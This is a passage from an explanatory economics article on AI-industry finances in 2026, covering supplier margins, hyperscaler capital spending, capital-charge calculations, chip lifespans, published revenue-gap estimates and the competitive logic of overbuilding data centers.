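The three chip companies earned about $168 billion in the quarter and the two clouds $29 billion. Some of this comes from outside AI, since memory and manufactured chips also go into phones and PCs, and the clouds have many non-AI customers.

Newton explains that suppliers' margins rise sharply in a shortage because factories cost about the same to run whether prices are high or low. When buyers bid prices up, nearly all of the increase becomes profit. Falling prices cut profit in the same way. Between 2022 and 2023, SK hynix's revenue fell about 27%, and its operating margin went from 16% to −24%.

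Memory makers now hope to avoid another such collapse through long-term contracts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees the industry's cycle of boom and bust giving way, for now, to a business limited by supply. SK hynix told investors that agreements with 14 major customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the shortage to last through 2030. A contract protects a margin only if it fixes the price as well as the quantity and the customer can still pay when demand falls.

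Some profit may be moving from Nvidia to its suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) of 71% to 72% next quarter, down from 74.8%. On its forecast revenue of $130 billion, that is about $4 billion less gross profit. Expensive memory could explain the drop, but so could the launch of a new generation of chips. TSMC's gross margin also fell as it shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

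Cloud providers are gaining too, apparently not at the chipmakers' expense. Google Cloud's operating income roughly tripled in a year, though its figures include office software and sales of Google's own AI chips. Cloud margins also look better now than they will later, because depreciation on the newest equipment has barely started.

Developers' margins on serving customers seem to have improved too. In July, Newton cited gross margins of 33% to 44% for Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the rough estimate of 80% from Anthropic's second-quarter accounts. So profit has grown at every stage of the chain, fastest in memory, with little sign yet that it is shifting from chipmakers to developers.

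Slok of Apollo calculates that operating margins averaged 41% for chips and equipment and −59% for models and applications (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*). He considers this distribution dangerous, arguing that the chip profits come out of capital raised by the companies losing money, and that these companies must keep raising money or increase their revenue for the profits to continue.

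Nvidia's operating income for the quarter was more than four times Anthropic's revenue, so the imbalance is real. But Slok's account leaves out the hyperscalers' profits from advertising, retail and software, which are an important source of money. It also fits Anthropic poorly. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and its operating loss was about 4% of revenue, so the −59% average must reflect much larger losses elsewhere.

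High revenue per employee can make a developer look more profitable than it is. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any big public technology company. Much of that money goes to suppliers of computing. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data center.

### Revenue taken from rivals

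A seller can also earn more than the value it adds. Suppose a company sells a document-search tool to 1,000 customers for $100 a month each, and the tool costs $30 a month per customer to run. A newcomer launches an AI version that has the same price and running cost but is worth $5 a month more to each customer. Everyone switches. The newcomer now makes $70,000 a month in profit, the old company has lost the same amount, and customers are only $5,000 a month better off. The newcomer's profit is 14 times the value it added. Economists call this business stealing, though it is legal.

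A company's sales often grow both because its market is expanding and because it is taking share from rivals. Haranas reports that spending on cloud infrastructure rose 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter. Google's share rose from 13% to 16%, while Amazon's fell from 29% to 26% and Microsoft's from 20% to 19%. The three extra points added about $5 billion to Google's quarterly sales, and market growth would have added nearly $8 billion even at its old share. Amazon's cloud revenue also grew, so the rivals missed out on additional sales rather than losing existing ones.

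Some businesses buy AI mainly to take customers from each other. If better ad targeting helps one shoe shop attract another's customers, both shops may end up paying for it while selling about as many shoes in total. Each shop really is willing to pay, but adding up the amounts they would pay would overstate what the economy gained.

Nordhaus's estimate largely avoids this problem, because the loser's falling profits appear in the same national figures as the winner's rising ones. Someone who owns shares in the whole market has more reason to care where a company's profits come from than someone who owns only that company, since a chatbot's gains may be a search engine's losses. Alphabet's investors worried about such losses in October.

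### Three capture shares applied to $1 trillion

Suppose AI creates $1 trillion of value a year for users and sellers together, after the real costs of providing it. The last column shows how much capital each level of profit would support at an 8% annual return.

| Capture share | Sellers' yearly profit | Users' yearly gain | Capital earning 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 billion | $970 billion | $375 billion |
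| 10% | $100 billion | $900 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| 30% | $300 billion | $700 billion | $3.75 trillion |

If sellers kept 3% of the value, their profit would be an ordinary return on only about half of what four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The 3% row gives sellers less than Nordhaus's result would, because his 2.2% comes on top of a normal return on capital. If AI sellers earned a normal return plus 3% of the value, their total profit would depend mostly on how much they had invested.

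Consumer chatbots are probably closer to the first row than to the third. By the Stanford survey's figures for 2025, American users' net gain was at least eight times what they paid, so revenue was at most about 11% of the total value, and profit was far less. Sellers could keep a higher share on sales to firms where they can set prices by comparison with wages, but that depends on few vendors being able to do the job.

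Nvidia's operating income, at its latest quarterly rate, is about $310 billion a year, slightly more than all sellers together would earn in the 30% row. If sellers together kept 10% of the value, AI would have to create more than $3 trillion a year to support Nvidia's profit alone. The chips Nvidia sells now will be used for several years, so the value can come later than the profit. But if customers keep buying at this pace, they will need that much value every year.

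## Calculating the revenue that capital spending requires

Nvidia can keep earning at that rate only if its customers make enough from the chips to keep buying them. Its biggest customers are hyperscalers, which report their capital spending every quarter. An analyst can calculate the revenue this spending requires with the formula for mortgage payments, plus assumptions about how long the equipment lasts and how many companies take a margin before the money reaches the cloud provider. Estimates published since 2024 range from $600 billion to more than $6 trillion.

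### What the hyperscalers spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers, collected from company filings and forecasts. The last column of the table gives the companies' more recent guidance. Fitzgerald compiled it in late October for the first four, and *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) reported it for Oracle.

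| $ billions | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 estimate | Latest guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 | 90–95 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 810–835 |

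The forecast of $755 billion is already too low. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The new total of about $820 billion mixes two periods because Oracle's guidance covers its fiscal year to May 2027. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), Oracle spent $28.5 billion in one quarter, more than in all of fiscal year 2025.

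No company has given a formal figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for the first four add up to $985 billion, and Fitzgerald independently expects about $1 trillion.

The companies also define capital spending differently. Microsoft includes finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases, and Oracle leaves out chips that its customers supply. Future commitments are separate from capital spending. Alphabet had $924 billion of them at the end of September, for computing capacity, equipment and energy.

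The five companies don't report how much of this spending is for AI. Some of it pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers, and at Amazon only about 65% of third-quarter spending went to AWS. One way to estimate the AI share is to subtract what the companies were spending before the boom. If their non-AI spending had stayed at the 2022 level of $155 billion, AI would account for about $665 billion of the $820 billion, or about $590 billion if non-AI spending had grown by 10% a year. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) put the share at about two-thirds early in the year.

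A count of the whole industry has to include companies outside the five. Shah (2026), in *The $500 Billion Question*, estimated about $850 billion of AI spending in 2026 by adding Oracle, the neoclouds and newcomers to the four largest spenders. SpaceX alone spent $15.8 billion on AI in the second quarter. Shah seems to count nearly everything the four companies buy as AI, so the total is probably too high.

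### Turning an outlay into a yearly charge

The yearly capital charge is the equal payment that repays an outlay over its life and also pays investors a return on the part not yet repaid:

yearly capital charge = outlay × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return investors require and n is the number of years the asset earns money. For $1,000 at 10% over three years, the annual charge is $402. In the first year, $100 of that is the return and $302 repays the outlay, leaving $698 still to be repaid. The return falls to $70 in the second year, and the third payment clears the balance.

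The hypothetical cloud provider that paid $4 million for chips has to cover a capital charge of $1.06 million a year if the chips last five years, plus $300,000 a year for power and staff. Its annual income of $1.44 million covers both. If the chips last only three years, the capital charge rises to $1.61 million and the provider falls about $470,000 a year short.

For the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the formula gives these yearly charges:

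| Return required | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $293 billion | $189 billion | $163 billion |
| 10% | $304 billion | $199 billion | $173 billion |
| 15% | $331 billion | $225 billion | $199 billion |

With a five-year life and a 10% return, the annual charge is $199 billion, of which $151 billion is depreciation and $48 billion is the return to investors. Shortening the life to three years adds $104 billion to the charge, while raising the return to 15% with a five-year life adds only $26 billion. If the outlay is $820 billion, every figure in the table rises by about 9%.

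These charges apply one useful life to everything the companies buy, but buildings last much longer than chips. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's finance chief as saying that about 65% of the quarter's technical spending went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of about six years, and 35% on data centers with lives of seven to 40 years. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

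With Alphabet's split and a 20-year life for the buildings, the annual charge on $755 billion is about $160 billion if the equipment lasts five years and $228 billion if it lasts three. These figures are a fifth to a quarter lower than in the simple version, but they hold only if somebody keeps buying new chips to put in the buildings.

### From the data center to the user

Electricity adds little to the capital charge of $199 billion. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, $755 billion buys about 15 gigawatts, and running that all year at $80 per megawatt-hour costs about $11 billion. Staff, maintenance, network connections and insurance cost more. A reasonable guess for all running costs, including electricity, is $50 billion a year.

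The cloud companies would then need $249 billion a year, but they mostly don't sell to the final user. Anthropic spent roughly half its revenue on computing in mid-2026. If all developers did the same, they would need revenue of about twice what they pay the cloud companies. Application companies also add a markup. The last row of the table assumes that a third of developers' sales go through application companies, and that users pay $50 for every $30 those companies spend on models.

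| Yearly amount needed to support one outlay of $755 billion | |
|---|---|
| Capital charge (five years, 10%) | $199 billion |
| Power, staff and other running costs | $50 billion |
| Cloud companies' revenue | $249 billion |
| Developers' revenue, if computing takes half of it | $498 billion |
| Users' payments, including application companies' markup | about $610 billion |

The same data centers therefore require $249 billion or $610 billion in revenue, depending on who is paying. Critics often compare the larger figure with the revenue of a few developers, while defenders compare the smaller one with the revenue of the whole cloud business. A fair test compares required and actual revenue at the same layer. The required revenue also depends heavily on the developers' margin. If computing took 80% of their revenue, they would need $311 billion instead of $498 billion.

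The formula also works backwards, from a rental contract to the most a cloud company can afford to pay for its chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that the Chinese company Tencent was renting 100,000 AI chips from Oracle for five years. That comes to $14,000 a year per chip, or $1.60 an hour. If running each chip costs $2,000 a year, the remaining $12,000 a year repays about $45,000 over the five years at a 10% return. Oracle earns more than 10% if each chip, with its share of the building, cost less than that. Neither company has said which chips they are, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

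### What repeated spending adds up to

The charge on a single year's capital spending understates the annual cost the companies must cover, because they spend again the next year. Suppose they spent $755 billion every year and had to start covering each year's spending the following year.

| Year of charges | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| First | $199 billion | $304 billion |
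| Second | $398 billion | $607 billion |
| Third | $598 billion | $911 billion |
| Fourth | $797 billion | $911 billion |
| Fifth and after | $996 billion | $911 billion |

The total stops growing once the oldest equipment retires as fast as new equipment arrives. At that point, the total is slightly smaller with a three-year life than with a five-year life, but the companies own three years' worth of machines instead of five, so each machine has to earn about 50% more.

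Actual spending has risen steeply, and the charges lag it by a year. The next table uses Wachter and Wachter's yearly totals at a 10% return. The last two rows count only spending above $155 billion a year, as a rough measure of AI spending.

| Capital charge due | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, five-year life | $440 billion | $686 billion |
| All spending, three-year life | $548 billion | $895 billion |
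| AI part, five-year life | $237 billion | $483 billion |
| AI part, three-year life | $361 billion | $708 billion |

The comparable charge for 2026, on the AI part with a five-year life, is only about $78 billion. It rises sixfold in two years, while revenue that doubles every year rises only fourfold, so AI revenue that looks adequate now could keep doubling and still fall behind by 2028. Most of the 2028 charge comes from the 2026 and 2027 outlays, so companies can still reduce it by spending less next year.

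### How long AI chips keep earning

Hyperscalers mostly spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. They used to assume four, and the change raised reported profits. Amazon has partly reversed the change. Dubach reports that the company wrote off some equipment early at a cost of $920 million, then cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five starting in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

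Critics think the chips' useful life is nearer three years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. The investor Michael Burry estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The gap could be larger because spending has been so high. If 65% of $755 billion in spending went on equipment, depreciation on that equipment would be $82 billion a year over six years and $164 billion a year over three.

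Graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, rarely wear out in three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collected replacement records from a university supercomputer in Illinois, which replaced six cards out of about a thousand. The yearly replacement rate was 0.36% for one generation and 0.82% for the next. The 9% yearly failure rate often quoted from Meta is based on interruptions to a training run, most of which a restart fixes.

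Zeoli also notes that Google and Microsoft retired three older generations of chips seven to nine years after launch. Those ages overstate the working life of many chips. A cloud provider that bought a chip three years after launch and retired it nine years after launch used it for six years.

A chip can be worth running even when its rent is too low to repay its purchase price. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, draws about 0.4 kilowatts, so a year's electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $280. Even at a rent of 50 cents an hour, the chip brings in $4,380 a year, so its owner would switch it off only to use the space or power for something better. But $4,380 a year for five years would repay an investment of less than $17,000 at a 10% return, even before running costs. The continued use of old chips therefore shows that the hardware lasts, but judging whether the investment paid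 off requires knowing the rents.

Rents for AI chips have been strong recently. Oracle told investors in September that it had renewed or resold every expiring chip contract at 20% above the old price, according to 龙's account of the earnings call. Most of those chips were at least four years old, and 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips were in use. Tom's Hardware reported in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that the neocloud CoreWeave had signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip came out.

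Those prices come from a shortage, as Ducellier (2026) points out in *Oracle arrive à revendre des capacités de GPU vieilles de 4 ans*. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that an owner will accept any rent that beats leaving a powered rack idle, and a customer will pay up to what it would cost to produce the same computing itself. Prices sit near the top of that range when chips are scarce and could drop a long way when they aren't.

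Cape Fear Advisors also warn that the two sides of a renewal may not be independent. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it. CoreWeave's lenders, who have money at stake, agreed to treat the chips as losing all their value evenly over six years.

Rents that fall with age also change how soon the revenue has to arrive. If income drops by a fraction g each year, the first year's income must be

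outlay × (r + g) / (1 − ((1 − g)/(1 + r))^n)

With a 10% return, a five-year life and rents falling 30% a year, the $755 billion outlay has to bring in $337 billion in its first year and $81 billion in its fifth. If rents stayed level, it would have to bring in $199 billion a year. Zeoli argues that falling rents, rather than the six-year life, make hyperscalers' profits look better than they are, because their accounts spread the cost evenly while the chips earn most of their money early.

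Based on evidence from late 2026, five or six years looks like a reasonable estimate of an AI chip's working life, and three looks too short. Income in the later years is less certain. It would be high if the shortage lasted, but a glut could mean that a chip that works for six years earns only as much as one that works for three.

### Sequoia, Bain and Gartner

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated in 2024 that AI spending required $600 billion of revenue. He took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of data-center chips, about $150 billion, and doubled that figure to cover buildings, power and other costs. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50% margin. The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetimes. People usually quote it as a yearly requirement, which is correct only if chip sales continue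 at the same rate.

The starting figure is now more out of date than the multiplier. Nvidia's quarterly sales have since reached $115.8 billion, so the same method would now give about $1.9 trillion in required revenue, or somewhat less excluding its chips for gaming and other uses.

*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consulting firm Bain, estimated that the computing power needed by 2030 would take $500 billion of capital spending a year. In Bain's analysis, cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue, so $500 billion would require $2 trillion of yearly revenue. Bain estimated that even if companies moved all their own computing budgets to the cloud and also spent what AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would fall $800 billion short.

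In 2026 Bain estimated that yearly spending would reach up to $1.5 trillion by 2031 and that paying for it would require more than $6 trillion a year in revenue (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). The required revenue tripled because expected spending tripled, while the ratio between them stayed at about four to one.

With steady spending and equipment that lasts five years, the capital-charge formula gives cloud companies charges and running costs of about 1.65 times their yearly outlay. If they spent $500 billion a year, they would need roughly $825 billion of revenue, less than the $1.2 trillion Bain thought was available. Bain's ratio is higher because it comes from businesses that sell a lot of software and services on top of their machines. When the formula is extended to users, with the margins assumed earlier for developers and application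 companies, it also gives about four times the outlay. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore plausible as the amount users would have to pay, but too high as the amount clouds would have to collect.

Cloud companies now spend far more than a quarter of their revenue on capital. AWS's capital spending was $51.1 billion in the third quarter, about 11% more than its sales. Spending at that rate is normal during a rapid expansion but would be ruinous if it continued indefinitely.

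The research firm Gartner calculated in October 2026 that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and the returns investors expect. It forecast that the data centers will bring in at most $3.6 trillion. Both numbers are totals for several years, so they can't be compared directly with Bain's yearly figures. Spread over 2026 to 2030, they would average $1.7 trillion and at most $720 billion a year.

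If Gartner's $8.5 trillion includes full repayment by 2030 of equipment bought in 2029 and 2030, the test is too strict. With level spending and a five-year life, only ten of every 25 yearly charges on equipment bought in the five years through 2030 fall due by the end of that year. Much of the shortfall would then consist of later charges on equipment still in use. If Gartner counted only what falls due by 2030, the shortfall is as large as it appears.

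Wachter and Wachter reason in the other direction, assuming that the companies invest sensibly and working out what they must be expecting. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, and the spending estimated for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has jumped about 2.7-fold. This helps explain what the companies are betting on, but it can't show that the bet is sound, because Wachter and Wachter start by assuming that the companies are right.

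### Revenue that came sooner, or through another business

Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low. Projections in late 2025 put Anthropic's 2028 revenue at about $70 billion, but its run-rate passed that level by the end of September 2026. In February 2026, Dubach thought industry-wide AI revenue might reach $80 billion to $120 billion for the year. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now look likely to take in $85 billion to $89 billion. Gartner's $3.6 trillion could also prove too low. But spending forecasts have also been too low. Bain forecast spending of $500 billion a year for 2030, and spending reached that level in 2026, so faster revenue growth hasn't closed the gap.

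Dubach also divided 2025 AI revenue of $40 billion to $60 billion by AI capital spending of $300 billion and got a coverage ratio of about 0.15. It is fairer to compare revenue with the yearly charge on that spending, which is $79 billion a year for five years. Revenue was roughly 50% to 75% of that charge. Even this overstates coverage, because developers can't pay all their revenue to cloud providers.

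Cloud companies' own sales give a more direct test. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, rose 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). Together with AWS and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, they brought in about $43 billion more per quarter than a year before, or $173 billion more per year.

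The companies' 2025 outlay, excluding all of Meta's spending and Amazon's spending outside AWS, requires about $87 billion of revenue a year for five years to cover capital charges and running costs. The clouds' new revenue covers that twice over. The equivalent figure for the 2026 outlay is about $200 billion, so cloud revenue would have to grow by slightly more in 2027 than it did over the past year. That seems achievable while customers are still waiting for capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which alone would add about $175 billion a year.

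Cloud providers' new revenue is the best evidence that their capital spending is paying off, although some of it comes from ordinary computing or from AI developers spending investors' money. Cloud providers can therefore earn enough to justify their spending before the developers earn enough to justify theirs.

Hyperscalers can also earn a return on AI spending without selling AI, and most published calculations leave this out. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter, up 12% from a year before, an increase of about $27 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused a third of that increase, it brought Alphabet $9 billion a year, compared with a capital charge of roughly $53 billion a year over five years on its 2026 spending of about $200 billion.

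Search revenue hasn't grown faster as queries have increased. It grew by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, as Chittum reported, before slowing to 12%. Part of Alphabet's spending may be defensive. If 10% of its searches would otherwise move to rival chatbots, the investment protects about $25 billion of revenue a year, which is very valuable to Alphabet's shareholders but adds nothing to the industry's total revenue.

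Meta depends most heavily on this kind of return, because it builds mainly for its own use. At $140 billion, its 2026 capital spending carries a charge of about $37 billion a year over five years, which advertising and new products have to cover. Meta told investors that its AI, Muse, currently takes a lot of computing to run. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make Muse profitable once its sales are large.

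## Why companies spend ahead of earnings

Data centers take time to build, so companies must order them before they know how much customers will buy. According to Amazon's summary of CEO Andy Jassy's April 2026 letter to shareholders, AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it bills customers. A fast-growing business can therefore spend more on capacity for next year's customers than this year's customers pay it.

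### Six years of negative cash flow

Suppose the invented cloud company buys $4 million of chips in its first year, doubles its order each year through the fourth, and then orders $32 million every year. Starting a year after purchase, each $4 million of chips brings in $1.44 million a year for five years and costs $300,000 a year to run.

| $ millions | Chip purchases | Revenue | Running costs | Free cash flow |
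|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| Year 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −6.9 |
| Year 3 | 16 | 4.3 | 0.9 | −12.6 |
| Year 4 | 32 | 10.1 | 2.1 | −24.0 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 21.6 | 4.5 | −14.9 |
| Year 6 | 32 | 33.1 | 6.9 | −5.8 |
| Year 7 | 32 | 43.2 | 9.0 | +2.2 |
| Year 9 | 32 | 57.6 | 12.0 | +13.6 |

Every purchase earns a return of about 13% a year, yet the company has negative cash flow for six years and spends more than three times its revenue in the fourth year. With these chips, spending stays above revenue as long as orders grow by more than about 23% a year. Once orders level off, spending settles at 56% of revenue.

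Amazon reported the same pattern for the year to March 2026, when its cash from operations rose 30% to $148.5 billion while its free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Jassy wrote that AWS went through this in its first period of rapid growth and "liked the results."

The spending is a mistake if the customers don't come, but the accounts for the first four years look the same either way. By the end of the fourth year, the invented company has spent $60 million, including $32 million on an order that hasn't earned anything yet. If demand stopped growing then, more than half the chips it had bought would sit idle.

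Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this risk on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic would have to reserve the necessary computing a year or two in advance. If it reserved $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He planned for slower growth and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers. But revenue grew at close to the tenfold pace, reaching a run-rate of $81 billion by October, and Anthropic had to rely on its expensive short-term contracts.

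Amodei also argued that an AI developer's profit depends largely on how well it forecasts demand. In his simplified example, a developer reserves $100 billion of computing. It uses half to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand were only $90 billion, serving customers would take $30 billion of computing, research would get $70 billion, and the developer would lose $10 billion. If demand were $240 billion, the developer would make a profit of $140 billion but have only $20 billion of computing left for research. A large profit can therefore mean that a developer reserved too little computing.

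### What companies must expect in order to break even

Wachter and Wachter's figure of a 2.7-fold rise in AI-sector productivity depends on the assumption that companies expect at least to break even.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where Y is output, z is productivity, K is capital, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, which they set at one-third. A company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If productivity rises, equipment earns more and the company wants proportionally more of it, so a company that triples its capital must believe that its productivity has tripled. The required return cancels out because it is the same before and after the jump.

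The five largest hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced equipment losing 25% of its value a year, which implies a starting stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the same companies spend $2,452 billion, including the forecast for 2026 and the estimate for 2027. If productivity rises by a factor of e^ξ and δ is the yearly rate of depreciation, then

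e^ξ = (total spending ÷ starting capital + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ) = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.69

The calculation splits the spending into three parts. About $155 billion replaces old equipment in the first year, $1,050 billion raises the stock of equipment from $620 billion to $1,670 billion, and a total of $1,250 billion pays for replacing a quarter of that larger stock in each of the next three years.

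The AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of the economy | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
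| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. The other two depend on the coin flips. Jessica Wachter defended these in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026) as the best way to represent that nobody knows. Her interviewer thought 30% might be fairer than 50%, which would cut the average gain across the three rows from 26% of GDP to 16%. Even the 5% gain is far above task-based forecasts such as Acemoglu's.

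In the first row, the companies' bet succeeds, but yearly investment still settles about 60% below the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 because they only need to replace what wears out. A chipmaker whose investors expected orders to stay at the 2027 level would be in trouble even though its customers had been right to invest.

The estimate of 2.7 depends on the inputs. The table shows two of Wachter and Wachter's own tests and three other tests that use their model with different assumptions.

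| Assumption | Implied rise in AI-sector productivity |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7-fold |
| Capital loses 15% of its value a year (their test) | 2.2-fold |
| Spending in 2027 only matches the 2026 forecast | 2.4-fold |
| Spending added to the stock in the year it happens | 3.5-fold |
| Half of the 2022 spending, and the same amount each year since, had nothing to do with AI | 4.4-fold |
| Each company calculated separately (their test) | from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle |

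The fourth row is higher because the main formula assumes that companies expand in the first year and then spend three years replacing worn-out equipment. Companies actually spend most of the money in 2026 and 2027, so less of the equipment they buy has worn out by the end.

None of these tests shows whether the companies are right, since the formula would still give 2.7 if managers were wildly overoptimistic. A listener asked whether the paper simply assumed that the investments were rational. Jessica Wachter agreed that it did, and argued that the largest companies have allocated capital well over the past 20 years or so. The interviewer replied that these companies had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta's big spending on its own new ideas, such as the metaverse, had mostly failed.

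Productivity statistics offer a more independent test. The model assumes the first jump happened before 2024. The AI sector would then produce 93% more with the same equipment, enough to raise total factor productivity across the economy by nearly 3%. That gain hasn't appeared. According to Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, total factor productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms worked their staff and equipment. That figure doesn't cover the surge in labor productivity later in 2026.

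The model also leaves out falling AI prices and any benefit to the rest of the economy, so GDP could rise by more than 5% while the companies that paid for the data centers earn too little.

### The race between companies

A company may also build early because it fears what its rivals will do. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a company that controlled all of AI would take its time, even if it knew the technology would be as important as the internet. It would wait for revenue and learn from each data center before building the next.

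According to *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), large firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two cloud companies compete for customers who will bring in $40 billion after running costs. Building in step with demand costs a company $10 billion, and building early costs $16 billion. If both make the same choice, they split the market. If only one builds early, it wins 80% of the customers.

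| Profit of A, profit of B ($ billions) | B waits | B builds early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | −2, 16 |
| A builds early | 16, −2 | 4, 4 |

A earns more by building early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build early and make $4 billion each, when they could have made $10 billion each if both had waited. An investor who owns only A's shares should want A to build early, while one who owns shares in both companies would prefer that neither did.

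Executives have described their choices in similar terms. In 2024, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," as *AI Capex Arms Race* reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was definitely possible, but Meta has since roughly doubled its yearly spending. Jassy wrote in 2026 that Amazon is "not going to be conservative in how we play this."

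The dilemma depends on how many customers an early builder wins. In the example, building early is the better choice only if the early builder captures more than 65% of the market. The evidence for an advantage that large is mixed. Google gained three points of the cloud market in a year, which is worth a lot of money but is far short of taking over the market. Amodei expects three or four companies to share the AI market, as in cloud computing. But a lead in computing could matter more if it allowed a company to train a much better model than anyone else's.

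*The AI investment race* (2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, estimates the size of this effect. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and spend about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times where demand responds less to price. In the second case, extra capacity attracts few new buyers, so companies mostly take business from one another. If the 1.5 ratio applied to the $755 billion of spending forecast for 2026, about $250 billion would be excess. Fortune (2026) reports that, in a related analysis by the Bank, the sector's combined gain after investment costs could turn negative in bad scenarios.

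*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about new models. Its estimates suggest that developers invest too little, because users keep part of the benefit of every improvement. A planner who counted users' gains as well as developers' would value a slightly better model 17% more than its developer does. This doesn't contradict the finding on overbuilding, since society can have too many data centers and too little model development. The paper also tested a game in which developers chose when to release models, and found that the planner would release them more often than competing developers do.

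A company can also be right to fear its rivals and still make a bad investment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that defensive spending can destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. In the example, B's early building cuts A's profit from $10 billion to $4 billion at best. A's spending prevents a larger drop, but an investor who counted the revenue it protects as growth would pay too much for A's shares.

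### Motives that shareholders may not share

Managers can gain from bets that lose money for shareholders. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy a million shares at $100 each, and the shares now trade at $100. A huge data center project has an equal chance of moving the price to $140 or $50. On average, shareholders lose $5 a share. The chief executive makes $40 million if the project works and loses nothing if it fails, for an average gain of $20 million. Executives who already own many shares have much less reason to take such a bet.

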